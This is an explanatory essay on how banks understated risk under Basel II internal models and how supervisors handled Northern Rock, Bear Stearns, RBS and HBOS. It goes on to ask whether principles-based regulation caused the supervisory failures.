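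The study has weaknesses that the German one does not. It compares banks' estimates with one another rather than with actual defaults, so it can't show which bank was right. On average, only 2.4 banks reported on each loan, so one unusual bank could shift the median a good deal. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital.

The two studies also differ on which borrowers' risk banks understated most. Behn and colleagues found the greatest understatement for the safest companies and argued that small cuts in estimated risk save the most capital there. Plosser and Santos found that banks with little capital understated risk more for riskier borrowers, and argued that a bank must cut a high estimate by more to save the same amount. Both arguments follow from the shape of the Basel formula. Because the theory that banks understated risk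 to save capital can explain either result, neither result supports it much, and the comparisons between banks with different amounts of capital are more persuasive.

Trading provides a more direct test, because a bank finds out within a day whether it has lost more than its value at risk. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, studied banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013 and found that a bank's losses exceeded its value at risk substantially more often in the quarter after its equity fell. An early draft (2014) reported three times as many such losses after a one-standard-deviation fall in equity.

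A market crash could produce this pattern even if banks were not deliberately under-reporting risk, since it reduces their equity and also makes models based on calmer data fail. Begley and colleagues did find that under-reporting was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under stress. To test whether banks under-reported to save capital, they used a point in the Basel rules at which the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. Ordinary market turbulence should not affect banks differently on either side of that point, and they report that the results support a causal link.

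A bank can report less trading risk without breaking any rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data by hand on the methods that banks chose for value at risk, including how they simulated losses and how much history they used. The reported risk differed systematically with these choices, and banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. A supervisor who examines one bank at a time will have trouble telling a strategic choice from a legitimate difference in method, because each method may be defensible. To see the pattern, the supervisor has to compare the banks that chose a method with those that didn't.

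### Why reported risk fell after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, tried to separate the possible causes across many more countries. They followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. All the banks received approval to use internal models for lending. After approval, the average bank's risk-weighted assets fell from 51.5% of its total assets to 48.6%. This raised its capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

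Some reduction was to be expected, because the Basel Committee had wanted to reward banks for adopting models. Mariathasan and Merrouche considered four explanations:

- Banks had moved into safer loans. When the researchers controlled for types of loan, the overall effect became statistically insignificant, but only 148 observations had enough detail. It remained for banks with little capital.
- The models measured risk more accurately than the old fixed weights. In that case, reported risk should have risen at banks that were about to fail. It did rise at failing banks that had not adopted models. It did not rise at those that had, and at the ones with little capital it fell.
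- The models contained honest mistakes. Then banks with little capital, whose reported risk fell most, should have made more bad loans, and the researchers found no sign that they had.
- Banks had manipulated the estimates. Then closer scrutiny should have limited the fall, and it was indeed smaller in countries with stronger external audits and larger where supervisors had many banks with models to oversee.

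The evidence on failing banks is the most striking, because a bank's model could show falling risk shortly before a government had to rescue the bank. The attempt to distinguish mistakes from manipulation is less convincing. The researchers doubt that a supervisor would know enough to improve a bank's model, so they treat the effect of scrutiny as a sign of manipulation, but a good auditor can also find an honest mistake. They also acknowledge that weak banks may have been slow to admit that their loans had gone bad, which would make their models look better than they were. They reasonably conclude from indirect evidence that manipulation explains part of the decline.

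### The London Whale

JPMorgan, the largest American bank, made the best-known change to a risk model in January 2012. Its Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Traders in the office's London branch had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. One of these traders was called the London Whale by others in the market because his trades were large enough to move it.

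That month the office exceeded its limit on value at risk, and its positions helped push the whole bank over its own limit. The office was already preparing a new model, and staff pressed for quick approval. According to a 2013 report by the US Senate's investigations subcommittee, the new model cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. The office was back within its limit without selling anything, and its traders then enlarged their positions. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on them that year.

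JPMorgan's own investigation, also published in 2013, found that employees ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility that the model measured. In May 2012 the bank dropped the model and corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

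The faulty formula looks like an honest error, but incentives may still have played a part. The office wanted a lower figure because of its limit, and senior managers had also told it to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The traders therefore had little reason to look for an error that halved the reported risk, though they would have had good reason to look for one that doubled it. An organisation can end up with biased models without anyone planning it, if people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

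The new model did not cause the whole loss. Value at risk covers a single day, and the losses built up over months, so even the old model would not have shown a loss of billions. But it would have kept the office over its limit, and managers would have had to decide how to respond.

### Whether a simpler measure predicted failure better

If banks' models understated risk where it mattered most, a measure that didn't use them might have given a better warning. In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued that simple rules may work better in finance because a complex model needs far more data than anyone has about rare crises. They compared this to a dog, which can catch a frisbee without knowing physics by following a simple rule, such as running so that the frisbee stays at a constant angle in its view. Among about 100 large banks,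 they found that the pre-crisis leverage ratio, which doesn't weight assets by risk, distinguished banks that later failed from those that survived better than the risk-weighted capital ratio did.

The leverage ratio divides capital by total exposures without adjusting for risk, so a bank can't improve it by lowering its risk estimates. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, cited Haldane and concluded that the Basel Committee should move away from risk-based measures altogether.

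In the 2012 version of *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche compared how well the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted capital ratio predicted bank failure between 2007 and 2010. For banks under Basel II, the leverage ratio was more reliable when the risk of a crisis was high, but the risk-weighted ratio was better when it was low. For other banks, the two did about equally well. Risk weights were therefore informative in ordinary times but less reliable in the conditions that capital requirements mainly exist for.

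The leverage ratio has its own weakness, since it treats £100 of government bonds and £100 of speculative property loans alike. It also depends on banks valuing their assets honestly. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite research by Huizinga and Laeven, who found that banks tended to overvalue assets linked to property, which makes any capital ratio look better than it is.

European regulators did not generally enforce a leverage ratio before the crisis, so most European banks had little reason to manipulate theirs. The ratio's good record from that period therefore shows only how well it worked while few banks were trying to satisfy it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people have to meet a target for it. A leverage ratio would lose some of its predictive value if banks responded to it by buying the riskiest assets they could find.

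### What closer inspection found

When the European Central Bank took over supervising the eurozone's largest banks in 2014, it inherited hundreds of internal models that national supervisors had approved. Between 2016 and 2021, it carried out a targeted review with 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The corrections it required raised the risk-weighted assets covered by those models by about €275 billion, or 12%. At a capital requirement of 8%, that increase equals about €22 billion of additional capital.

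Supervisors had already approved these models as sound, so the size of the correction is evidence about the original approvals as well as about the banks. We can't tell from the review how much of the shortfall was deliberate. When inspectors found too little data or poor documentation, they often required the bank to add a safety margin, which raises the total whether or not the original estimate was wrong. Still, if the mistakes had been random, correcting them should have lowered many requirements and raised others, but the overall effect was a substantial increase.

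The German researchers suggest why the earlier supervisors might have missed so much. A supervisor usually examined one model at a time, while the researchers could combine five years of results from 45 banks. In a single portfolio of safe companies, a few extra defaults may be bad luck. Suppose a bank reports a 0.1% annual chance of default for each of 1,000 companies, and the true figure is 0.3%. It should expect three defaults a year instead of one, but about 20% of the time it will have one or none, and even three would be weak evidence that its estimate was too low. The bank will therefore have held too little capital for years by the time the evidence is clear.

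Banks also faced little punishment if their estimates turned out to be too low. Plosser and Santos point out that the rules for loan models specified no penalty for poor performance. Trading models did carry a penalty, a higher multiplier. But *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) examined when banks revised their models and concluded that the actual penalties gave them only weak reasons to improve their models and failed to deter misreporting. A bank with too little capital benefits immediately from a low estimate, and is penalized later only if losses arrive and its supervisor acts on them.

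## How supervisors handled Northern Rock, Bear Stearns, RBS and HBOS

In July 2007 the British mortgage bank Northern Rock told shareholders that it would raise its dividend because adopting Basel II had cut its risk-weighted assets by 44%. Seven weeks later, its depositors were queuing to withdraw their money. Over the next thirteen months, the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in New York, and the British government had to rescue two much larger banks, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and HBOS.

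Official inquiries into all four firms examined what supervisors knew, asked and did. In several, regulators investigated themselves or their predecessors, so their criticisms of the supervision are more credible than their defences of it.

### Northern Rock and its absent supervisors

Northern Rock was a building society, a savings and mortgage lender owned by its members, until it became a shareholder-owned company in 1997. According to Shin (2009), in *Reflections on Northern Rock*, its assets rose from £17.4 billion in June 1998 to £113.5 billion in June 2007, or about 23% a year. Ordinary savers could not supply money that fast, and their share of the bank's funding fell from 60% to 23%. The rest came mostly from wholesale markets, where the bank borrowed from other financial institutions and sold bonds backed by its mortgages. Other British banks also came to rely more on non-retail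 funding, but much less than Northern Rock did. At the median large bank, it rose from 28% of the total in 2000 to 48% in 2007.

These figures were in Northern Rock's published accounts. The FSA had classed the bank as a "high-impact" firm, one whose failure would do serious damage. Such firms received a formal risk review every few years and "close and continuous" supervision in between. After the bank failed, the FSA's internal auditors examined how this supervision had worked between January 2005 and 9 August 2007.

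Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reports that they counted eight close and continuous meetings in those two and a half years: none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the seven took place on a single day and two were telephone calls. Over the same part of 2007, supervisors held an average of 43 such meetings with each of the five largest retail banks.

*FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reports that the auditors found agendas for five of the meetings that did take place but a typed record of only part of one, so it is hard to know what was said. The supervisors also had an incomplete idea of close and continuous supervision. They gave the auditors no sign that they understood it meant regularly reassessing the bank's risks as its business changed.

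Responsibility for supervising Northern Rock moved repeatedly. A department that mainly supervised insurance companies oversaw the bank until June 2006. The bank then passed to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group, and it was not grouped with the other deposit-taking banks until February 2007. Three heads of department were responsible for it during the period.

The FSA's formal review of Northern Rock in February 2006 was the best chance to notice how unusual the bank had become. But the FSA did not require supervisors to give the review panel developed financial analysis, so the panel had no comparison of Northern Rock's funding with other banks'. The supervisory team proposed another full review in two years, but their managers extended this to three, which The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* describes as the lightest regime available. Northern Rock was also the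 only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme.

Others at the FSA shared the blame with the junior staff. The department responsible for large banks had lost 20 staff in four years because the FSA believed it could manage with fewer but better supervisors. Senior staff were busy with takeovers, including rival bids by Barclays and RBS for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The FSA had also assumed that the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of cash in a crisis, so banks' funding seemed less urgent.

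The auditors stressed that Northern Rock got much less attention than other big banks. Its case is therefore good evidence that the FSA's system could lose track of an important firm, but weaker evidence of how the FSA supervised the firms it was watching.

### The approval and the dividend

The FSA did look closely at Northern Rock's application to use its own models for its mortgages. The bank was open about why it wanted this. According to MPA's *Northern Rock reveals strong Q1 trading*, it said early in 2007 that it expected to be "a major beneficiary" of Basel II and would prefer to give the excess capital to shareholders through higher dividends.

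The FSA approved the application on 29 June 2007. A blog post, *Northern Rock* (2007), quotes the results that the bank published on 25 July:

- Risk-weighted assets at the end of June fell from about £33.9 billion under Basel I to £18.9 billion under Basel II, a reduction of some 44%.
- The risk weight on its residential mortgages fell from 50% to a figure in the mid-teens.
- The interim dividend rose from 10.9p to 14.2p a share, or 30.3%.
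- The bank expected to return a further £300–400 million of capital over three to four years.

At 8%, the minimum capital for these assets would fall from about £2.7 billion to £1.5 billion, which was 1.3% of the bank's total assets. The transitional limits in Basel II would have delayed most of that reduction, which may be why the bank planned to return capital over several years. The directors described the medium-term outlook as "very positive".

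The higher dividend can't have caused the collapse, though it looks terrible in retrospect. It was due on 26 October, and by then Northern Rock had withdrawn it and was relying on loans from the Bank of England. There is also little reason to think the models were badly wrong about the mortgages at the time. The bank had almost no subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit), and Shin found no outward signs in 2007 that its lending quality was seriously deteriorating.

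The approval reveals more about the FSA's priorities. Its staff had spent time checking how many of Northern Rock's borrowers might default, but hardly anyone was asking whether the bank's lenders would keep lending to it. Supervisors had held a proper set of meetings with the bank's management on only one day that year, and less than three months later the FSA let the bank announce that it would hold less capital.

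### A run that began out of sight

On 9 August 2007 the markets for short-term borrowing between financial institutions nearly froze after the French bank BNP Paribas closed three funds that had invested in American subprime mortgages. Northern Rock depended on lenders in those markets. It told the FSA about its difficulties on 13 August, and the Bank of England learned of them the next day. For a month the authorities tried to resolve the problem privately, perhaps by finding a buyer.

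On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for help. The Bank confirmed this the next morning, and queues formed outside the branches. *The Failure of Northern Rock* (Bruni and Llewellyn, 2009) puts withdrawals at around £3 billion in three days, about 11% of the bank's retail deposits. Withdrawing was sensible because British deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so a saver with £35,000 in the bank could lose £3,300. The queues ended after the government guaranteed all deposits at the bank.

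By then the more damaging run had already happened. Shin explains that institutions that had made short-term loans to Northern Rock declined to renew them when they fell due. This kind of wholesale funding fell from £26.7 billion in June to £11.5 billion in December, and by the end of the year Northern Rock owed the Bank of England £28.5 billion.

Models like those the FSA had approved don't measure the risk that a bank's lenders won't renew their loans. Suppose a bank has £100 of sound mortgages, funded with £5 of capital and £95 of borrowing, and £25 of the borrowing falls due within three months. If the lenders won't renew, the bank needs £25 in cash. It can't use the £5 of capital, which it has already lent to homebuyers who will repay it over 25 years. Even if the model correctly predicts that few homebuyers will default, the bank can't repay its lenders.

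Marco Onado, a contributor to Bruni and Llewellyn, thinks this explanation understates the role of capital. He argues that Northern Rock exploited the capital rules to grow as fast as possible on as little capital as possible, and that many large European banks had done something similar. With more capital, Northern Rock would probably have kept some of its lenders for longer. But the money it needed from the Bank of England was about ten times its minimum capital under Basel I, so no plausible increase in the requirement could have replaced the funding it lost.

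### Whether closer supervision would have saved Northern Rock

The FSA maintained that proper supervision of Northern Rock might have made no difference. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that the standard of supervision had been unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether this had affected the outcome (Langton 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). Its chairman, Callum McCarthy, had told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the FSA had not failed and that predicting the effects of the credit crunch was "nearly impossible", though he accepted there was a gap in its stress tests (*FSA under fire over Northern Rock*).

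The House of Commons Treasury Committee was more critical in its *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008 as *The Run on the Rock*. It said Northern Rock's directors were mainly responsible for the bank's difficulties and called their business model reckless. It concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty to make sure that the bank did not endanger the wider system.

Sants was right about August 2007. Once the markets had closed, a diligent supervisor could have done little more than call the Bank of England sooner. But the auditors' criticisms go back to 2005, when there was still time to make the bank slow its growth, borrow for longer periods or arrange emergency credit. Asking for this would not have required extraordinary foresight, because the Bank of England and, to a lesser extent, the FSA had been warning for more than a year before the crisis that markets were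 underpricing risk. Bruni and Llewellyn also record warnings that heavy wholesale funding left Northern Rock itself exposed. The FSA needed to ask what the bank would do if the markets closed, and it could have done so without predicting when they would.

The FSA responded with annual reviews of high-impact firms, six-monthly checks on supervisors and 100 extra staff, but kept its philosophy. After reading the audit, its board confirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation" and repeated that firms' own boards and managers were primarily responsible for their soundness, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*.

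### An American programme that firms could choose to join

The FSA had clear legal authority over Northern Rock but hardly used it. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the big investment banks' broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that bought and sold securities for customers and for the firm. But it had no comparable authority over the parent companies or their many other subsidiaries.

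In 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme to fill this gap. A parent company could volunteer to let the SEC supervise the whole group. In return, its broker-dealer could calculate its capital with mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard capital rule. Ford treats the programme, like Basel II, as a form of principles-based regulation.

American firms had another reason to join, because a European Union directive could restrict their European operations unless a US regulator supervised the whole group. Five investment banks joined under the SEC's direct supervision: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. Citigroup and JPMorgan also used the new capital method, but the Federal Reserve already supervised them.

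The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) sets out what the firms had to do. Each parent company had to:

- keep capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, calculated on the Basel standards, or warn the SEC if it was likely to fall below that;
- hold enough liquid assets to survive for a year without any new unsecured borrowing;
- maintain and document a system for controlling risk across the group;
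- report regularly to the SEC and open its books to inspectors.

The five firms together had balance sheets worth trillions of dollars. To supervise them, the SEC had about 13 staff who monitored the firms in teams of three, and seven inspectors. They worked mainly through meetings and informal discussions with the firms, and read their financial filings.

### How Bear Stearns met the requirements and collapsed

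Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five and dealt heavily in mortgage-backed securities. In June 2007 two hedge funds it managed collapsed because of subprime losses, and from then on the SEC checked the firm's capital and liquidity every day. The firm stayed above its capital requirement throughout. Its liquid assets rose from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to a peak of $21 billion in early March 2008, more than four times the $5 billion it had to hold.

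In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash, and lenders stopped renewing their loans. By Friday it needed emergency money from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which it received through JPMorgan. On Sunday it agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan to avoid filing for bankruptcy the next morning.

In its test, the SEC assumed that unsecured borrowing might disappear for a year, because an unsecured lender has only the borrower's promise. It assumed that secured lenders might ask for better terms but would keep lending, because they hold securities they can sell if the borrower fails. But secured lenders stopped lending to Bear Stearns. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told the Senate that some had refused even when offered securities that came from government-backed agencies and were worth more than the loan.

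Bear Stearns understood the risk of losing secured borrowing better than its regulator, the SEC. By late 2006 it was developing a 60-day stress test that did not assume such borrowing would remain available. In November 2006 it also began arranging committed credit lines, which lenders can't withdraw at will. But the firm didn't act quickly or thoroughly enough to survive, and the SEC's requirements continued to assume that secured borrowing would be available.

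Cox described Bear Stearns as well capitalised and blamed a loss of confidence. The SEC Office of Inspector General, advised by the finance professor Albert Kyle, doubted that liquidity and capital were separate problems. By March 2008 a ten-year bond recently issued by the firm yielded 4.6 percentage points more than US government debt, up from 3.62 points at issue. The firm had also been replacing unsecured borrowing with secured borrowing for more than a year. Both facts suggest that lenders were not confident that its capital would protect them. The Inspector General concluded that Bear Stearns met the SEC's capital requirements but had too little capital to satisfy the lenders it depended on.

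The firm's assets were about 33 times its capital, so a fall of around 3% in their value would have wiped out that capital. The firm could still meet a 10% capital requirement because the requirement applied to risk-weighted assets. A firm with capital equal to 3% of its total assets passes if its average risk weight is 30% or less.

### Warnings that led to nothing

The SEC's staff had noticed many of the problems at Bear Stearns. Before the firm joined the programme, they knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had exceeded its own limits. They also knew its leverage was high. In early 2006 they believed the firm was making its balance sheet look better at the end of each quarter, which suggests it knew its leverage worried people.

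They also knew that its control of mortgage risk was poor. At various times, the firm's risk managers lacked expertise in mortgage securities. Its risk department was persistently understaffed and lost important people during crises. Risk managers also worked so close to the traders that their independence was doubtful. The firm was slow to review its mortgage models and failed to update them as the market changed.

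The Inspector General found no sign that the SEC had made Bear Stearns reduce its mortgage holdings or its leverage. Kyle also did not find that the SEC had ever required the firm to raise more capital before March 2008, or informally pressed it to. In Kyle's view, the staff behaved as though they had no mandate to ask for more capital while the firm's ratio stayed above the 10% minimum, though the Basel standards that the programme followed called for supervisors to step in early and demand more capital from a firm with unusual risks.

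The SEC had also cut corners on its own procedures. It approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before its inspectors had finished examining them. The programme's rules required each firm's external auditors to review its risk management system, but SEC staff let internal auditors do this instead, though the staff had no authority to waive the rule. External auditors have conflicts of interest too, but internal auditors are less independent because they work for the firm. The SEC thus gave up one of the few independent checks on systems that its small staff could not examine in depth.

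### What the SEC disputed

SEC managers agreed with 21 of the Inspector General's 26 recommendations. The division that ran the programme rejected three, which concerned completing inspections before approving firms, following up problems that inspectors had already found, and firms' plans for communicating in a crisis. The division that reviews companies' public filings rejected the other two, which concerned its late review of Bear Stearns' annual report.

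The SEC's more important defence was that no regulatory model for commercial or investment banks, including the Basel standards, had allowed for a firm losing all access to secured borrowing even when it had high-quality collateral. The SEC's assumption that such a firm could always borrow something was conventional, but the 60-day test shows that at least one of the firms it supervised had already begun to question it.

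The division also maintained that leverage was not directly related to liquidity. This is true in a narrow accounting sense, since a highly leveraged firm can hold plenty of cash. It is less convincing as a description of lenders' behaviour, because a lender who hears a rumour about a firm will worry more if a 3% loss would make the firm insolvent.

The Inspector General called it indisputable that the programme had failed in its mission to spot weaknesses that might endanger the financial system and act on them quickly. But his audit did not set out to explain why Bear Stearns collapsed, and he claimed no direct connection between the collapse and the failings he found. He also relied on the firm's own capital and liquidity figures without recalculating them. The audit therefore shows that the SEC saw serious risks and didn't act, but it doesn't show that action would have saved the firm.

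### Cox's verdict on voluntary regulation

By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. With no firms left to supervise, the SEC ended the programme. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox said the past six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that letting firms leave whenever they liked had weakened the SEC's mandate, and he attributed the Inspector General's main findings to the lack of any agency with legal authority over the parent companies.

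Cox's argument has some merit, because an official who asks a firm to shrink its most profitable business will be less persuasive if the firm can reply that it might withdraw from supervision. Before the Inspector General reported, Cox was already asking Congress to make supervision compulsory.

Cox's explanation that the SEC's programme failed because it was voluntary conveniently moved much of the blame from the SEC to the law. But an investment bank that left would have lost its favourable capital treatment and risked trouble in Europe. The SEC also needed no new law to finish its inspections before approving firms or to insist on external auditors. Kyle found no informal pressure on Bear Stearns to raise capital, so the SEC never discovered whether the firm would have refused. The strongest evidence against Cox's explanation comes from Britain, where the FSA's supervision was compulsory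 and Northern Rock's supervisors did even less.

### The dispute over the leverage cap

Many accounts of the crisis give the 2004 rule a larger role. According to these accounts, investment banks could not borrow more than a fixed multiple of their capital until the SEC removed the limit, and they then took on the debt that destroyed them. Lee Pickard, a former head of the SEC division that regulated the firms, made an influential version of this argument in August 2008. The SEC Office of Inspector General quotes him blaming Bear Stearns' losses on "inadequate net capital and the lack of constraints on the incurring of debt".

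The earlier rule let broker-dealers choose between two requirements. The first was to keep debt below 15 times net capital, a measure that counts mainly assets a firm can sell quickly. The second was to keep net capital of at least $250,000 or 2% of certain amounts that customers owed the firm, whichever was greater, and it set no limit on leverage. Both requirements applied to the broker-dealer, not its parent company, whereas Bear Stearns' leverage ratio of 33 to 1 was for the whole group.

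Erik Sirri, who ran the same division when Bear Stearns failed, rejected the popular account in an April 2009 speech. He said the SEC had not undone any leverage restriction in 2004, because the large firms' broker-dealers had long used the second option. The economist Andrew Lo reached the same conclusion in a 2012 review of books about the crisis. He presented the story as an example of how an error can spread through newspapers and scholarship when it fits what people already believe. He also cited figures showing that some of the investment banks had been more leveraged in the late 1990s than in 2006, which would have been impossible under the supposed cap.

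Sirri was defending his own division, but the text of the old rule supports him, and Lo had no such stake. They appear to be right on the narrow point that the SEC didn't abolish a cap on the investment banks' leverage, because no such cap existed.

The 2004 rule is still open to criticism. It let broker-dealers calculate their capital with models, and the Inspector General names this favourable treatment as one of the reasons firms joined. The rule also gave the SEC oversight of the parent companies for the first time, but the SEC chose not to set a leverage limit for them, although American banking regulators had one for banks. The more defensible criticism is that the SEC missed an opportunity to impose a cap. It is uncertain how much difference a cap would have made, since that would have depended on its level.

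### RBS

RBS was one of the largest banks in the world, so the FSA is unlikely to have overlooked it. In its results for the first half of 2007, the bank reported a Tier 1 capital ratio of 7.4%, against an international minimum of 4%. This ratio compares a bank's higher-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets. RBS also said that the FSA had endorsed its preparations for Basel II and that it would be among a small group of firms allowed to use the advanced method for lending (American Banker's *Royal Bank Scotland 1st Half Table Of Financial Results*).

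In October 2007, a month after the run on Northern Rock, RBS led a group of banks that bought ABN AMRO. A year later RBS was close to running out of cash, and the government eventually put £45.5 billion into it.

The FSA published its report on RBS's failure in December 2011, after a request from the Treasury Committee. According to the summary in MPA's *Treasury Committee forces FSA report into RBS failure*, the FSA concluded that poor decisions by RBS's management and board ultimately caused the failure. It also concluded that deficient international capital and liquidity rules had made the crisis much more likely, and that its own approach to supervision had not challenged the bank enough.

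The FSA listed six factors in RBS's failure: weak capital, dependence on short-term wholesale funding, doubts about the quality of its assets, heavy losses on credit trading, the purchase of ABN AMRO, and the wider crisis, which made the other five worse. ABN AMRO was the biggest acquisition in RBS's history, but RBS bought it on very limited information, which the FSA found amounted to two lever arch folders and a CD.

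Weak capital comes first on that list even though RBS, like other large banks, reported a ratio well above the minimum. Onado cites International Monetary Fund figures for the ten largest listed banks in Europe and the United States, whose Tier 1 ratios averaged 7–9%. A supervisor who looked only at that ratio would have found nothing to object to. But the banks' total assets had doubled in five years to €15 trillion, while their risk-weighted assets had grown more slowly, to about €5 trillion. Their Tier 1 capital was therefore only about 2.3–3% of total assets.

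### HBOS

The mortgage lender Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form HBOS. HBOS funded itself more cautiously than Northern Rock, with about half its money coming from customers' deposits, according to RTÉ's *Northern Rock up 27% in first half*. But its corporate division lent heavily on commercial property and took large stakes in the businesses it financed. HBOS needed emergency loans from the Bank of England in October 2008, and Lloyds TSB took it over the following January.

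The FSA identified problems at HBOS early and raised them with the bank. In a February 2009 statement, it said it had found in 2002 that HBOS needed stronger controls, and had later required a report on the bank's risk management from the accountants PwC. At the end of 2004, it told HBOS that its risk profile had improved but that its risk managers still needed more influence over the business. In 2006, it warned that the bank's growth strategy posed risks to the whole group. HBOS kept growing, even though the FSA's record of contact with it was much better than with Northern Rock.

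The FSA's successors, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, reported on HBOS in 2015. They held its board and senior managers mainly responsible for the bank's failure, but also criticised the FSA for trusting those managers too readily and paying too little attention to the quality of the bank's loans and to its funding. Supervisors had instead spent much of their time on Basel II and Treating Customers Fairly. The FSA had reasons to pursue both projects, but neither was likely to reveal that HBOS was making bad property loans.

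The Treasury Committee later found "severe flaws" in the supervision of HBOS, according to Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures*. Regulators had repeatedly pleaded that the political climate favoured a light touch. The committee accepted that this argument might have some merit but thought it did little to justify what had happened, since Parliament had given the FSA independence by law. It also concluded that "detailed rules are no substitute for high-quality supervision" and wanted regulators to rely less on bureaucratic processes and more on judgement.

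### What the four cases share and where they differ

All four firms depended on lenders who could quickly withdraw their funding, and none of their supervisors had made them prepare adequately for that. Each supervisor had put considerable effort into risk-based capital, and the firms' capital figures looked reassuring. Northern Rock forecast a capital surplus seven weeks before its run, and Bear Stearns met its capital requirement in the week it collapsed.

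The amount of contact between supervisors and firms varied widely. The FSA barely met Northern Rock, while the SEC checked Bear Stearns' capital and liquidity daily for nine months, and the FSA wrote to HBOS about its controls for years. Northern Rock's case suggests a need for more supervisors and more meetings. The other cases suggest that supervisors must also be willing to make a profitable firm do something it doesn't want to do. *'FSA failed dreadfully' says Treasury Committee* quotes a July 2009 report in which the committee argued that the FSA had lacked the confidence to follow through with unpopular decisions when the industry or politicians resisted.

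The firms' losses differed too. Northern Rock's mortgages still looked sound when its funding disappeared. RBS and HBOS had made large losses or were about to, so cash alone could not have rescued them, and the government had to provide capital. Stricter requirements for liquid assets would have helped Northern Rock most, while HBOS needed someone to examine its property loans and stop it making more. Bear Stearns was in between, since it was still solvent by its own figures but its lenders had reasonable doubts about its mortgage securities.

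These four banks were also chosen because they failed. The FSA supervised HSBC and Barclays under the same approach, and neither needed capital from the British government. A fuller test would include how supervisors treated the banks that survived, but the official inquiries concentrated on the ones that didn't. Their findings can establish that supervisors missed or tolerated serious risks at these firms, but not how often well-run banks had the same kind of supervision.

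## Whether principles-based regulation caused the supervisory failures

The inquiries into the failed banks could establish what supervisors missed, but to blame principles-based regulation, we also need some reason to think that a regulator with a different kind of rulebook would have missed less. In 2009 many people assumed that it would have. Ford recounts that the financial journalist Felix Salmon, who still favoured principles, described himself as "a minority of one" in his newsroom. The FSA stopped calling itself principles-based and became an "outcomes-focused" regulator, a change that Black compares to a product recall.

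Ford and Black have written the fullest defences of principles-based regulation since the crisis. Neither is neutral, because Ford had advised a Canadian government panel on it and Black had studied it for most of her career. But both also criticise how regulators used it.

### The rival explanations

In October 2008 the government asked the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, to examine the crisis, and he published *The Turner Review* (2009) the following March. The FSA's announcement, in Mondo Visione's *The Financial Services Authority Publishes "The Turner Review"* (2009), lists three underlying causes: imbalances in the world economy, financial innovation of little social value, and deficient rules on banks' capital and liquidity. An "exaggerated faith in rational and self-correcting markets" lay behind them. Turner preferred this explanation to the simplest one, that broad principles let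 banks do as they liked and gave supervisors nothing definite to enforce.

Ford points out that the Turner Review barely mentions principles-based regulation. The review blames the FSA for believing that market discipline would contain risk, that managers should be mainly responsible for risk because they knew most about it, and that open markets protected consumers better than controls on products. Turner also told Parliament that politicians had pressed the FSA to be less intrusive. The law also encouraged restraint, because it required the FSA to have regard to the responsibilities of firms' managers. Black writes that the FSA increasingly cited this provision to defend its reluctance to intervene in business decisions.

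Ford puts more weight on how regulators delegated. They let banks measure their own risks because the banks knew more, but didn't hire and train enough people to narrow the gap. She calls the combination "internally incoherent". Regulators also didn't bring in outsiders who might have challenged beliefs that bankers and supervisors shared. Ford denies that the crisis discredits "new governance", the school of thought in which she places principles-based regulation. Under new governance, a regulator sets goals, lets firms try different ways of meeting them, compares the results and revises its requirements. In her view, financial regulators let this become something close to self-regulation.

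Black suggests that the FSA was "not principles based enough". When it launched the approach in 2007, its main example was Treating Customers Fairly, under which retail firms had to prove their results. It never asked banks for comparable proof that they were sound. Black traces this partly to how the FSA was organised. Different groups of officials had developed the principles and the system for deciding which risks to examine, and the two had little to do with each other. The FSA turned to the principles only when considering enforcement, usually after something had gone wrong. Yet Principle 4 required every firm to have adequate financial resources. A supervisor could have used it to ask Northern Rock what it would do if its lenders withdrew.

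*Paradoxes and failures* (Black, 2012) extends the criticism to four techniques that regulators used before the crisis: principles, meta-regulation, risk-based regulation and enrolment. Risk-based regulation concentrates on the firms and activities that seem most dangerous, and enrolment gives third parties part of the regulator's work. Black concludes that regulators using these techniques could be indulgent or out of touch, and that they focused heavily on systems an auditor could check. Enrolling others could also create new vulnerabilities. For example, many investors relied on credit rating agencies instead of assessing securities themselves, but the firms selling the securities paid for the ratings.

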